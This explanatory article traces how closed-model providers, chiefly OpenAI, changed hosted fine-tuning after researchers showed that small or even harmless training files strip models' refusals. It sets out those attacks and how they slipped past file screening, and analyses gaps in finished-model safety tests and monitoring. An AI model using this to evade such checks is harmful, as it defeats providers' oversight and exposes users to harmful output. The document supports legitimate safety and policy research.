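# How providers of closed AI models changed fine-tuning access after researchers showed that safeguards could be removed

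## How hosted fine-tuning works and where a provider can check it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access to these closed models through a service. Several providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs this training. The customer sends in a file of examples and gets back the name of a new model, but not its weights.

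Providers safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by putting filters around them. From October 2023, researchers published evidence that hosted fine-tuning could remove these safeguards. Such a finding is a disclosure, whether researchers publish it or report it privately to the provider. Over the next three years, providers added checks and changed who could fine-tune models, and OpenAI began to wind down its fine-tuning service. The dates of these changes are mostly easy to find, but it is much harder to establish which changes were responses to disclosures and whether they worked.

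### What training changes

A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its weights determine a probability for every possible next token. Fine-tuning takes a request x and the answer y that the customer wants, and measures how improbable the model currently makes that answer. The usual measure, the loss, is −log p(y | x), which equals the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of −log p(this token | the request and the answer so far). A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats.

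The loss is computed only on the customer's examples, so training does nothing to preserve the model's refusals unless some of those examples include them. The proportion of refusals also matters. OpenAI warns in *Fine-tuning best practices* that if 60% of the example answers are "I cannot answer this" when only 5% should be, the model will probably refuse far too often. A file with no refusals can make the model refuse less often.

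Not every provider lets fine-tuning change all of a model's weights. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines the update to a much smaller set of parameters and makes training faster and cheaper. Providers adopted LoRA largely to reduce costs, but it also affects safety.

### Why refusals give way

Refusal is more fragile than most of what a model has learned, partly because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing open models from Meta and Google with versions that had not gone through safety training. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety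 training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, so a small number of updates can remove the openings that refusal depends on.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the case that matters most for an honest customer by fine-tuning two small open models on 100 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples with nothing harmful in them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from answering 6.2% of the benchmark's harmful requests to answering 75.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3% to 63.6%. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. That is a larger loss than the mild one the researchers describe, but much smaller than the drop in refusals.

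Guo and colleagues examined the models' internal states layer by layer and found that a signal for refusal still built up after fine-tuning, but a signal for compliance now rose earlier and higher. In a Llama model with extra safety training, they copied the final layer's state from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned version, which restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal over compliance. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. They conclude that safety training mostly teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that further training disrupts this routing but leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact.

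This is one of several explanations. Other researchers blame a clash between particular training examples and the earlier safety training. When Guo and colleagues chose examples with little such clash, the damage was usually smaller, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the damage to some of the same model components carrying both refusal and the tendency to invent facts, so training that suppresses invention also weakens refusal. These explanations can all be partly true, and under each of them a provider can't assume that a harmless training file will produce a safe model.

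It is less clear how far these numbers apply to closed models. Guo and colleagues tested only models of seven and eight billion weights, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. With LoRA, the same Llama model answered 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, which is lower than before training, but 44.8% after 5,000. A hosted service that uses LoRA may therefore weaken refusals only a little on small jobs but a lot on large ones. In tests for *RefusalGuard* (2026), a proposed defence, ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on openly harmful data did. Refusal can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and that the effect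 lasted well past the opening words.

### A harmless job, from upload to use

A furniture retailer might want a model that answers support questions in its house style, which is short, courteous, and exact about the returns policy. The provider can intervene at five points: when it admits the retailer as a customer, when it receives the training file, during training, when the finished model is ready, and while the retailer uses the model. It has different information at each point.

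The retailer first needs an account. A provider can open training to anyone who pays, or it can gate access by admitting only customers it has invited, approved or verified. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has barred organisations with no history of fine-tuning, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for GPT-4o fine-tuning after 31 March 2026. At this stage the provider can learn who the customer is and perhaps how it has behaved before, but not what it will upload later. Any gate would also admit a customer like the retailer, whose model may still lose some of its refusals.

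The next step is to prepare the training file, which has one example conversation per line: a shopper's question and the reply the retailer would have liked to give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. At this point the provider can run training-file screening, an automatic check of the examples before training begins. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that all training data would pass through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer quoted the message that a failed file produces, which gives two possible grounds: the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it attempts to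 create outputs that would violate them. "Too many" suggests that the screen allows a few violations, which is sensible in a file of thousands of examples.

Screening can assess the examples but not the effect of training on them. The retailer's file would pass, as it should. A stricter screen will catch more bad files but also produce more false rejections, in which the provider blocks a legitimate file or model. The developer in that thread was sure that this had happened to a clean dataset. Even the strictest content screen would not prevent the result of Guo and colleagues, because their 100 examples contained nothing objectionable.

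Then the provider trains the model. The retailer can choose settings such as the number of epochs (full passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update) and the learning-rate multiplier (which scales the size of the updates). Or it can leave them to OpenAI, which recommends doing so at first. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives an example in which a file of ten short questions about the weather goes through ten epochs with a batch size of one. That makes 100 updates, and the job takes about fifteen minutes.

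The provider has the most control at this stage because training runs on its own machines. It can cap the settings, require LoRA, or mix safety examples into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues propose a modified loss that discourages large changes to the first few tokens of an answer. The metrics a provider sees during an ordinary run are of little use for safety. Loss and accuracy measure how closely the model reproduces the retailer's replies, and they would look excellent even as the model's refusals weakened.

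OpenAI also saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model, at the end of each epoch, and keeps the last three. A model sometimes improves early on and then starts to memorise its examples, so the retailer may prefer an earlier copy. OpenAI lets customers use every saved checkpoint like any other model, so a provider that tested only the last one would leave the earlier ones unchecked.

When training ends, the provider can run a finished-model evaluation, which tests the new model with the provider's own questions before the customer may use it. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm, and if the model fails too often in any one, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. This is the only check before use that tests the effect of training rather than what went into it, so only it has a real chance of catching the retailer's problem.

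Its weakness is that it works by sampling. If a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 questions on some subject, a test with 100 independent questions on that subject will miss the fault completely with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A pass threshold makes a miss more likely because it allows a few failures. A model can also behave well on the test questions and badly on questions that the test's designers did not think of. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well. The retailer will presumably do this with support questions held back from the training file, which will test the model's tone but not its refusals.

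Finally, the retailer starts using the model. The weights stay with the provider, so every question and answer passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can switch the model off. A developer that has released its weights has neither advantage. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers. It keeps the training file until the customer deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company warns account holders when it detects prompts or outputs that conflict with its rules.

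Monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs (an arrangement called Zero Data Retention) and in return makes them responsible for their users' conduct. It reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even a complete log usually records a harmful answer only after someone has received it, and the provider can't see what that person does with it.

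### When a measure counts as a response

Providers change their fine-tuning services for many reasons, including cost and the arrival of new models. A check that appears a month after an embarrassing paper may have been in preparation for half a year, so timing alone doesn't show that the paper prompted it. Evidence that a provider adopted a measure in response to a disclosure comes in three grades.

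The strongest evidence available to outsiders that a finding led to a change is a stated response, in which the provider says it made the change because of the finding. This is not quite proof, since a company has an interest in looking responsive and may mention only one of several reasons. The statement must also refer to the finding itself. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf explained that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". This gives the provider's motive but does not count as a stated response, because it refers to abuse in general and not to a particular disclosure.

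The next grade is a probable response, where the provider has not linked the change to the research, but the change follows the disclosure and fits it. A change fits if it affects the same product and relates to the weakness the researchers found. For example, the fit is close if researchers show that a file can pass screening and still produce an unsafe model, and the provider then starts testing finished models. A price rise in the same month would not fit. Researchers often tell a provider privately before they publish, so the interval starts when the provider learned of the problem, and a fix can come out before the paper does. Coincidence is always possible at this grade, but it becomes less likely as the interval gets shorter and the fit more specific.

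In the remaining cases there is no evidence of a response. Some measures existed before the provider heard of the problem, so they cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI, for example, announced its screening of training files at the launch in August 2023, and the published disclosures began in October. A later tightening of that screening could still count as a response. Other changes came after a disclosure but do not match the problem it described. Timing alone is not evidence of a response, because these services change so often that almost any change follows some disclosure.

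## August to December 2023: OpenAI opens fine-tuning and the first disclosures follow

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 22 August 2023, after a private beta. The uses its announcement listed mostly concerned the form of answers. Customers wanted replies that were short, always in German, in a strict data format or in their brand's voice. Some testers had cut their prompts by up to 90%, because the model had learned instructions that they used to send with every request. On certain narrow tasks, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match or beat the standard GPT-4, a much more capable model. Training was cheap, at $0.008 per thousand tokens. In OpenAI's example, three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40.

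None of these uses requires a model that refuses less. At launch, OpenAI said it was screening training data with the Moderation API and the GPT-4 system to "preserve the default model's safety features". This suggests that OpenAI saw fine-tuning as a risk to its safeguards before any disclosure. But its announcement addressed only the danger of unsafe training data, and researchers soon showed that this was too narrow.

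### How the two screens differ

The Moderation API is a classifier. It scores a piece of text for each category on a fixed list, such as hate or violence, and flags the text if a score is high enough. GPT-4 is a general language model, so a screen built on it can judge each example against written instructions about what counts as unsafe, and can take context into account better. A politely worded request for help defrauding pensioners contains no hateful or violent language, so a classifier that looks for those things may miss it, but a screen built on GPT-4 should catch it. The provider can also change the standard by rewriting the instructions, whereas adding a category to a classifier usually requires more training.

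The drawback of GPT-4 is its cost. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) lists GPT-4's older price as $0.03 per thousand input tokens. At that rate, having GPT-4 read a 100,000-token file once would cost $3.00, more than the $2.40 the customer paid for the whole training job. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list price, but the comparison shows why a provider might run a cheap classifier on everything and use the expensive model sparingly. OpenAI's August announcement did not explain how it divided the work between the two, what instructions GPT-4 received or how many unsafe examples a file could contain.

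OpenAI's error message refers only to "too many" violations, probably to allow for false alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless examples, a clean file of 1,000 examples would produce about ten false alarms, and the chance of none would be 0.99^1000, or less than 1 in 20,000. A provider that rejected every file with a single flag would turn away nearly all its larger customers. It can instead allow several flags per file or flag only the most blatant examples, but either choice lets some harmful material through.

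### The October disclosure

On 5 October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples, for less than $0.20, had overridden many of its safeguards. Peter Henderson, a member of the team, wrote in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that Meta's open Llama-2-Chat model had lost its safeguards with similar cost and effort. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private had given it little extra protection.

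The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary data. After one epoch on Alpaca, a popular public dataset of instructions and answers, the model gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the test requests. Harmful training data did much more damage, but this result matters more for most customers, who don't want to remove the safeguards. In both models, and with every ordinary dataset the team tried, safeguards weakened more in some categories of harm, including fraud and malware, than in others. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered those categories less thoroughly, though they can't rule out a bias in the pre-training text. Either way, an average over all categories would understate the damage in the worst-affected ones.

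These rates show how often a model complied with a harmful request, but not how much harm its answers could have done. Qi, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was "somewhat conceptual" because it ignored how realistic or serious each harm was, which they say experts in each field would need to judge. The finding is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning removed refusals, but weaker evidence about how much danger resulted.

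To find out how well screening could work, the researchers ran several tools over 100 openly harmful training examples. The Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Of two other classifiers, Perspective API flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. A judge that the researchers built from GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest score for harm, which supports the idea that a general language model makes a better screen than a classifier.

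OpenAI's own screen for training files, which already included a GPT-4 system, flagged none of the 100 examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set it to flag only much clearer violations than the tools they tested did. If so, the problem was how OpenAI used GPT-4, not what GPT-4 could recognise. OpenAI could have fixed that part of the problem by making the screen stricter, though it would also have wrongly rejected more data. But a stricter screen would not have helped with Alpaca, and the team also found data that weakened the safeguards even though none of the tools, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged it.

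The researchers therefore went beyond screening and mixed safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, into the training data. Adding 250 of these to the Alpaca data lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more soon stopped helping. The method worked better against deliberately harmful data, where 100 safety examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The fine-tuned model never became as safe as the original. The researchers expected this because OpenAI had trained the original to refuse with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a longer process guided by people's ratings of answers, and a few hundred example refusals are a poor substitute.

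Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to undo the damage in a small open model, so the benefit of such examples seems to vary a great deal, though the models and the training differed. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also proposed testing the finished model, a practice OpenAI later adopted, and warned that a model could pass such a test and still be unsafe. Their proposals help in judging OpenAI's later changes, because a provider responding to their paper would have had good reason to make its screen stricter, add safety examples during training or test the finished models.

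### What the researchers asked policymakers to do

Several of the same researchers took the finding to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a brief that Stanford HAI published on 8 January 2024. They began with OpenAI's argument that regulators should not treat GPT-3.5 and similar models as high risk if their providers exclude high-risk uses in their guidelines, periodically assess the potential for misuse and take reasonable steps to reduce it. That argument depends on the safeguards staying in place. If customers can remove them for a few cents, or weaken them by accident, a regulator who assesses only the original model has not assessed what people will use.

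Henderson and colleagues recommend telling customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Their example is a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that this has also removed its safety measures. OpenAI's August announcement could easily have misled such a company, because it presented the screens as a way of preserving the model's safety features. The October paper adds that if a customer removes the safeguards and harm follows, the customer's training may break the legal link between the harm and the company that built the model. The researchers thought it unclear whether current law would hold anyone liable.

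They also want policymakers to encourage companies to share their safeguards, so that customers can restore them after fine-tuning. Most companies kept their safeguards private, even when they released the models, and the brief says that "safety mechanisms should not be held back to retain a competitive advantage". This seems right for a provider's safety examples, which are of little use to a customer who can't see them. It is less clearly right for test questions and filter thresholds, which would also help someone trying to evade the safeguards. A provider could avoid the problem by adding its safety examples to every fine-tuning job itself, without publishing them.

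Henderson and colleagues also ask governments to write guidelines for publishing research that tests safeguards, and to create safe harbours that would protect researchers from legal liability for doing it responsibly. The guidelines would also restrain researchers, some of whom had published detailed attack instructions and links to real malicious websites. The October team had been more careful, withholding their test questions and nearly all of the models' harmful answers. They planned to release their code, but not all the data needed to repeat the attack.

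The most contestable part of the brief is its comparison of closed and open models. Henderson and colleagues argue that fine-tuning brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, and that lawmakers considering export controls on open models should take this into account. They therefore want policy to concentrate on how people use models and on sharing information and reducing risk, rather than on whether a model is open or closed. They also write that fine-tuning of closed models results in "the same risks", but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the risks become closer. Removing the safeguards was equally cheap for both kinds of model, but a provider of a closed model can still monitor the fine-tuned version and switch it off. The researchers accept that closed models may become easier to protect, although this may require companies to inspect all of their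 customers' data.

### GPT-4 opens by application

In August 2023, OpenAI promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for that autumn without mentioning any limit on who could use it. On 6 November, at its DevDay conference, it announced an "experimental access program" instead. OpenAI said that developers actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would get an option to apply, on the page where they managed their training jobs, as "quality and safety for GPT-4 fine-tuning improves". The first limit on who could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service was therefore based on experience, and developers who qualified still needed approval.

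Customers discussed access in *Any idea when gpt-4 fine tuning will be released for everyone?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One developer who had started fine-tuning only the day before had no access. Others, including some with a longer history, saw GPT-4 in the list of models, but when they tried to select it, they got a button for requesting access. The button led to a form in which OpenAI asked applicants for their specific uses so that it could tailor the product to them. One participant assumed that everyone could apply, so the rule was evidently not obvious to the people it affected.

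OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the limit, saying that preliminary results showed fine-tuning GPT-4 took more work to produce a meaningful improvement than fine-tuning GPT-3.5 had. This is plausible, since GPT-4 already did well at many of the things customers had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do. OpenAI repeated the point about quality on a later product page, *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. In November it mentioned safety only as something that had to improve alongside quality, and it did not explain what was wrong.

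Organisations with private datasets of at least billions of tokens could apply to the Custom Models programme, also announced at DevDay. OpenAI's researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for each selected organisation and could change every step of the training process. OpenAI warned that the programme would be very limited and expensive. Because OpenAI staff would work with the customer throughout, they could learn far more about its purpose than they could from an automatic screen.

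There is too little evidence to say that OpenAI probably limited GPT-4 fine-tuning in response to the October paper, which had appeared a month earlier. OpenAI knew about the paper, because the researchers had shown it their results before publishing. It had also promised GPT-4 fine-tuning without mentioning an application, and then introduced one. But it chose applicants by their history of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, which doesn't address the weakness the researchers had found. Such a history shows that a developer knows how to use the service, but an untrustworthy developer could have one too. The October team had such a history themselves. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for the limit. Whatever the motive, the limit reduced the number of people who could have misused GPT-4 fine-tuning.

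### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the October paper. The only account of its reaction comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who wrote that some mitigations "may be deployed" after their disclosure and continuing discussions with the company. They warned that this might prevent other researchers from reproducing their results. Their forecast does not show that OpenAI changed anything. The researchers were on good terms with the company, which had given them credits to use its models for research.

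The evidence is better for GPT-4. In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning could remove most of GPT-4's safeguards too. The researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, were red-teaming the model in collaboration with OpenAI, which means they tried to break its safeguards so that the company could fix them. In the April 2024 revision of their paper, they write that they disclosed their findings to OpenAI, which then introduced a set of mitigations. When they ran their tests again, they found that OpenAI was filtering out some harmful requests, which made the safeguards harder to remove, but that their own training examples still passed.

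The new filter counts as a probable response rather than a stated one because the account comes from the researchers, and OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed it publicly. The link is probable because the change affected the same product, addressed the same weakness and came after a private report to the company. OpenAI may have had other testers working on GPT-4 at the time, so the filter could have been a response to several reports. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but OpenAI must have made it by April 2024.

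In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that GPT-4's file screen had not stopped most of the researchers' attempts to misuse fine-tuning. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to this study either. It may have tightened the screen again without announcing it, which outsiders could have discovered only by testing.

OpenAI did reply to a disclosure about privacy that month. Rui Zhu, a doctoral student at Indiana University Bloomington, and his colleagues had used fine-tuning to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to reveal personal information, including the email addresses of *New York Times* staff. According to IBTimes UK's *New Study Links OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo To Alarming Privacy Threats*, 80% of the work addresses that the model gave for the employees tested were correct. A fine-tuned model could therefore expose people who had never used it. OpenAI replied that it was committed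 to safety and opposed requests for private data. IBTimes UK, which paraphrases the reply, mentions no change to the fine-tuning service.

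## 2024: Access widens and finished models are tested

At the start of 2024, paying customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo without applying for access, but they had to apply to fine-tune GPT-4. By 20 August, any paying customer could fine-tune GPT-4o, a newer flagship model. In that day's announcement, OpenAI also made its earliest known public statement that it tests fine-tuned models for safety.

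### April: more control for customers

OpenAI announced the year's first large change to the service on 4 April, in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). It reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. Even 200,000 models would be almost 900 a day, too many for staff to examine one by one, so any test of finished models would have to be automatic.

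The new features let customers change training settings on a web page, compare two models' answers side by side, and compute loss and accuracy over a whole validation set (examples held back from training) instead of a small sample. OpenAI also began saving a checkpoint after every epoch. From the same day, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers could set the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training and makes a job easier to repeat.

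With checkpoints, one fine-tuning job now produced several usable models, so OpenAI had more to check. The April announcement does not mention safety, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had not changed. In the same month, Zhan and colleagues reported that the company had added a filter to GPT-4 fine-tuning after receiving their private report, evidently without announcing it.

OpenAI also formally launched assisted fine-tuning, in which its technical staff help customers prepare data and use training methods that the ordinary service doesn't offer. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, spent several weeks with OpenAI fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries and a 33% improvement in recognising what a caller wanted. For Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, OpenAI altered every step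 of training and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. OpenAI had met only dozens of customers about custom models since November, while thousands of organisations used the ordinary service.

### July and August: from selected customers to all paying customers

OpenAI released GPT-4o to developers on 13 May 2024 and GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on 18 July. On 23 July, it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini to some customers, announcing the change in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Access went first to customers in usage tiers 4 and 5, which OpenAI assigns mainly by how much customers have paid. According to The Decoder, these customers had paid at least $250 and had made their first payment at least 14 days earlier. OpenAI promised in the post to extend access gradually to all tiers, but did not mention safety.

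The payment rule would have been a modest obstacle to misuse. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. Under the July rule, someone opening an account for that purpose would have had to spend $250 and wait two weeks, during which OpenAI could monitor the account. But OpenAI didn't present the rule as a safety measure, and companies often release a product to their largest customers first to limit the load on their machines. The rule lasted less than a month before a forum announcement, *OpenAI Expands GPT-4o Mini Fine-Tuning Access*, extended the offer to tiers 1 to 5.

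OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced on 20 August that developers on all paid tiers could fine-tune GPT-4o. A "handful of trusted partners" had tested this over the previous couple of months. One of them, Cosine, had trained the model on examples of software engineers at work and scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best result at the time. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-4o fine tuning* (2024) noted that customers could also still fine-tune the older GPT-4.

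Training GPT-4o cost $25 per million tokens, so three passes through a 100,000-token file would cost $7.50. Until 23 September, every organisation could train on a million tokens a day for free, enough to run that job three times. Even new customers on the lowest paid tier could train GPT-4o, whereas nine months earlier OpenAI had required developers to have a history of fine-tuning and then apply before they could train GPT-4.

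OpenAI's August announcement includes a short paragraph about "layered safety mitigations". For example, OpenAI would "continuously run automated safety evals on fine-tuned models" and monitor usage for violations of its policies. Both measures apply after training, whereas the August 2023 announcement described only screening files before training. The paragraph doesn't explain what happens to a model that fails the tests. "Continuously" could mean that OpenAI tested each model before the customer could use it, or from time to time once it was in service.

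OpenAI still screened training files, and the screening seems to have become stricter. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, customers complained that OpenAI rejected files for GPT-4o mini on tasks it had accepted for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In October, OpenAI let customers include images in their GPT-4o training files. According to an unofficial copy of its fine-tuning guide from about that time, OpenAI scanned the images, left out any that showed people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from programs), and trained on the rest. This was more lenient than its screening of text, where it rejected the whole file for "too many" violations. It also gave customers more information, because they learned why each image was left out.

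### How OpenAI tests a finished model

OpenAI describes its evaluation of finished models in its guide to supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it runs this evaluation on all fine-tuned models. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, posted a job log that shows where the evaluation comes in the process.

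The log begins with the job's creation at 15:31:07. OpenAI validated the files and started training within ten seconds. Training ended 47 minutes later, at 16:18:34, when the log records the new model, two checkpoints and the start of an evaluation "against our usage policies". So OpenAI tests the model only after training ends, but before it marks the job as successful.

In this case the evaluation failed because of an internal error. OpenAI's system tried three times and then marked the whole job as failed, although training had gone well. OpenAI apparently won't release a model it couldn't test, which is safer but can deny a model to customers who have done nothing wrong. The part that failed was called "refusals_v3", which suggests that OpenAI checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests and that this test had reached at least its third version.

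The log doesn't show whether OpenAI also tests the checkpoints. The guide refers only to "the resulting model", so OpenAI may not evaluate earlier checkpoints.

The evaluation has 13 categories, which the guide defines roughly as follows:

| Category | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| advice | Guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
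| hate | Hatred based on race, religion, gender or a similar trait |
| hate/threatening | Such hatred combined with violence or serious harm |
| highly-sensitive | Highly sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it |
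| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or mean to |
| sensitive | Sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury |

Most of these names also appear in OpenAI's Moderation API, and some of the definitions seem written for text in general rather than for a model's answers. For example, the "self-harm/intent" category describes statements that a distressed user is much more likely to write than a model. OpenAI defines four categories (advice, propaganda, sensitive and highly-sensitive) by whether the content breaks its policies, which doesn't help a customer work out what went wrong.

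OpenAI counts how many of the evaluated examples fail in each category and compares that number with a threshold set in advance. If a model exceeds the threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment. Separate thresholds suit the finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that fine-tuning weakened safety more in some categories than in others.

The customer can then read the results in the "moderation checks" section of the job, and OpenAI sends a message listing the failed categories. According to the guide, customers who manage their jobs through software can also look for events of the type "moderation_checks". OpenAI's technical reference for those events lists only two other types, so a developer who relied on it alone wouldn't know about this one.

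Suppose the furniture retailer's model fails in the "illicit" category. OpenAI suggests using the failed categories to decide what to add to the training data, and points to its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for how its models should behave. The retailer might add some requests for help with shoplifting, each paired with a polite refusal. But one participant in the thread about the broken evaluation warned that OpenAI's training-file screening sometimes rejects files for containing such safety examples. If so, the screening can prevent a customer from fixing a problem that OpenAI's test of the finished model has found.

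Publishing the failed categories helps honest customers at little risk, since OpenAI keeps the prompts and thresholds private. The guide does not include the warning that the Stanford HAI policy brief recommended, that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Without it, a retailer whose clean file produced a blocked model would have to guess why.

### A worked example with invented figures

OpenAI doesn't publish how many prompts it uses in each category or where it sets the thresholds. All the test sizes, thresholds and failure rates below are therefore invented. Suppose that OpenAI tests a model with 100 prompts in each category and blocks it if more than 5 answers in any category fail. Suppose also that each answer in a category fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that this category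 leads to a block is

P(block) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k from 0 to 5.

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways exactly k of the 100 answers can fail. The sum is the chance of five or fewer failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of six or more.

If the model has the same failure rate in all 13 categories and the categories are independent, it passes the whole evaluation with probability (1 − P(block))^13. The results are:

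| True failure rate | Chance of a block in one category | Chance of a block in at least one of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 8% | 67% |
| 5% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |

In a single category, this test separates models with a 1% failure rate from models with a 10% rate very well, but it does much worse in between. A model with a 3% rate is below the 5% limit and would pass any one category 92% of the time, yet OpenAI would block it in two out of three evaluations because it must pass all 13 categories. If the retailer trained an equally good model from the same file the next day, that model might pass. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer reported the reverse, a dataset whose model had passed once and later failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this, so chance may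 not have been the cause.

The 67% figure is correct only if the categories are independent. If several shared prompts, for instance because a threatening message about a religious group counted under both "hate" and "hate/threatening", their failures would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one block would be between 8% and 67%.

OpenAI could make such a test stricter by lowering the threshold. If it blocked models with more than 2 failures in 100, it would catch a 10% failure rate in a single category 99.8% of the time. But it would also block a model with a 1% rate in every category about two times out of three. With a fixed number of prompts, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

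More prompts reduce both kinds of error. With 1,000 prompts per category and a rule that blocks any model with more than 50 failures in a category, a model with a 3% failure rate everywhere would be blocked in well under 1% of evaluations, while a model with a 10% rate in any category would be blocked almost every time. But larger tests cost more. If answers average 200 tokens, a test with 100 prompts in each of 13 categories produces 260,000 tokens, which would cost $3.90 at the August 2024 list price for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. That is about half of the $7.50 that OpenAI would charge to train on a 100,000-token file. A test ten times as large would cost $39, not including grading. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it would still be hard to justify a test that cost several times as much as the training.

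A larger sample doesn't help if a category is too broad. "Illicit" could include anything from shoplifting to fraud. Suppose 10 of its 100 prompts are about fraud, and the fine-tuned model answers 40% of fraud requests but refuses everything else in the category. It would fail 4 prompts on average, and OpenAI would block it only about 17% of the time. With a separate category of 100 fraud prompts, the same model would almost certainly fail. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found some of the greatest weakening in fraud and malware, but neither has its own category among the 13.

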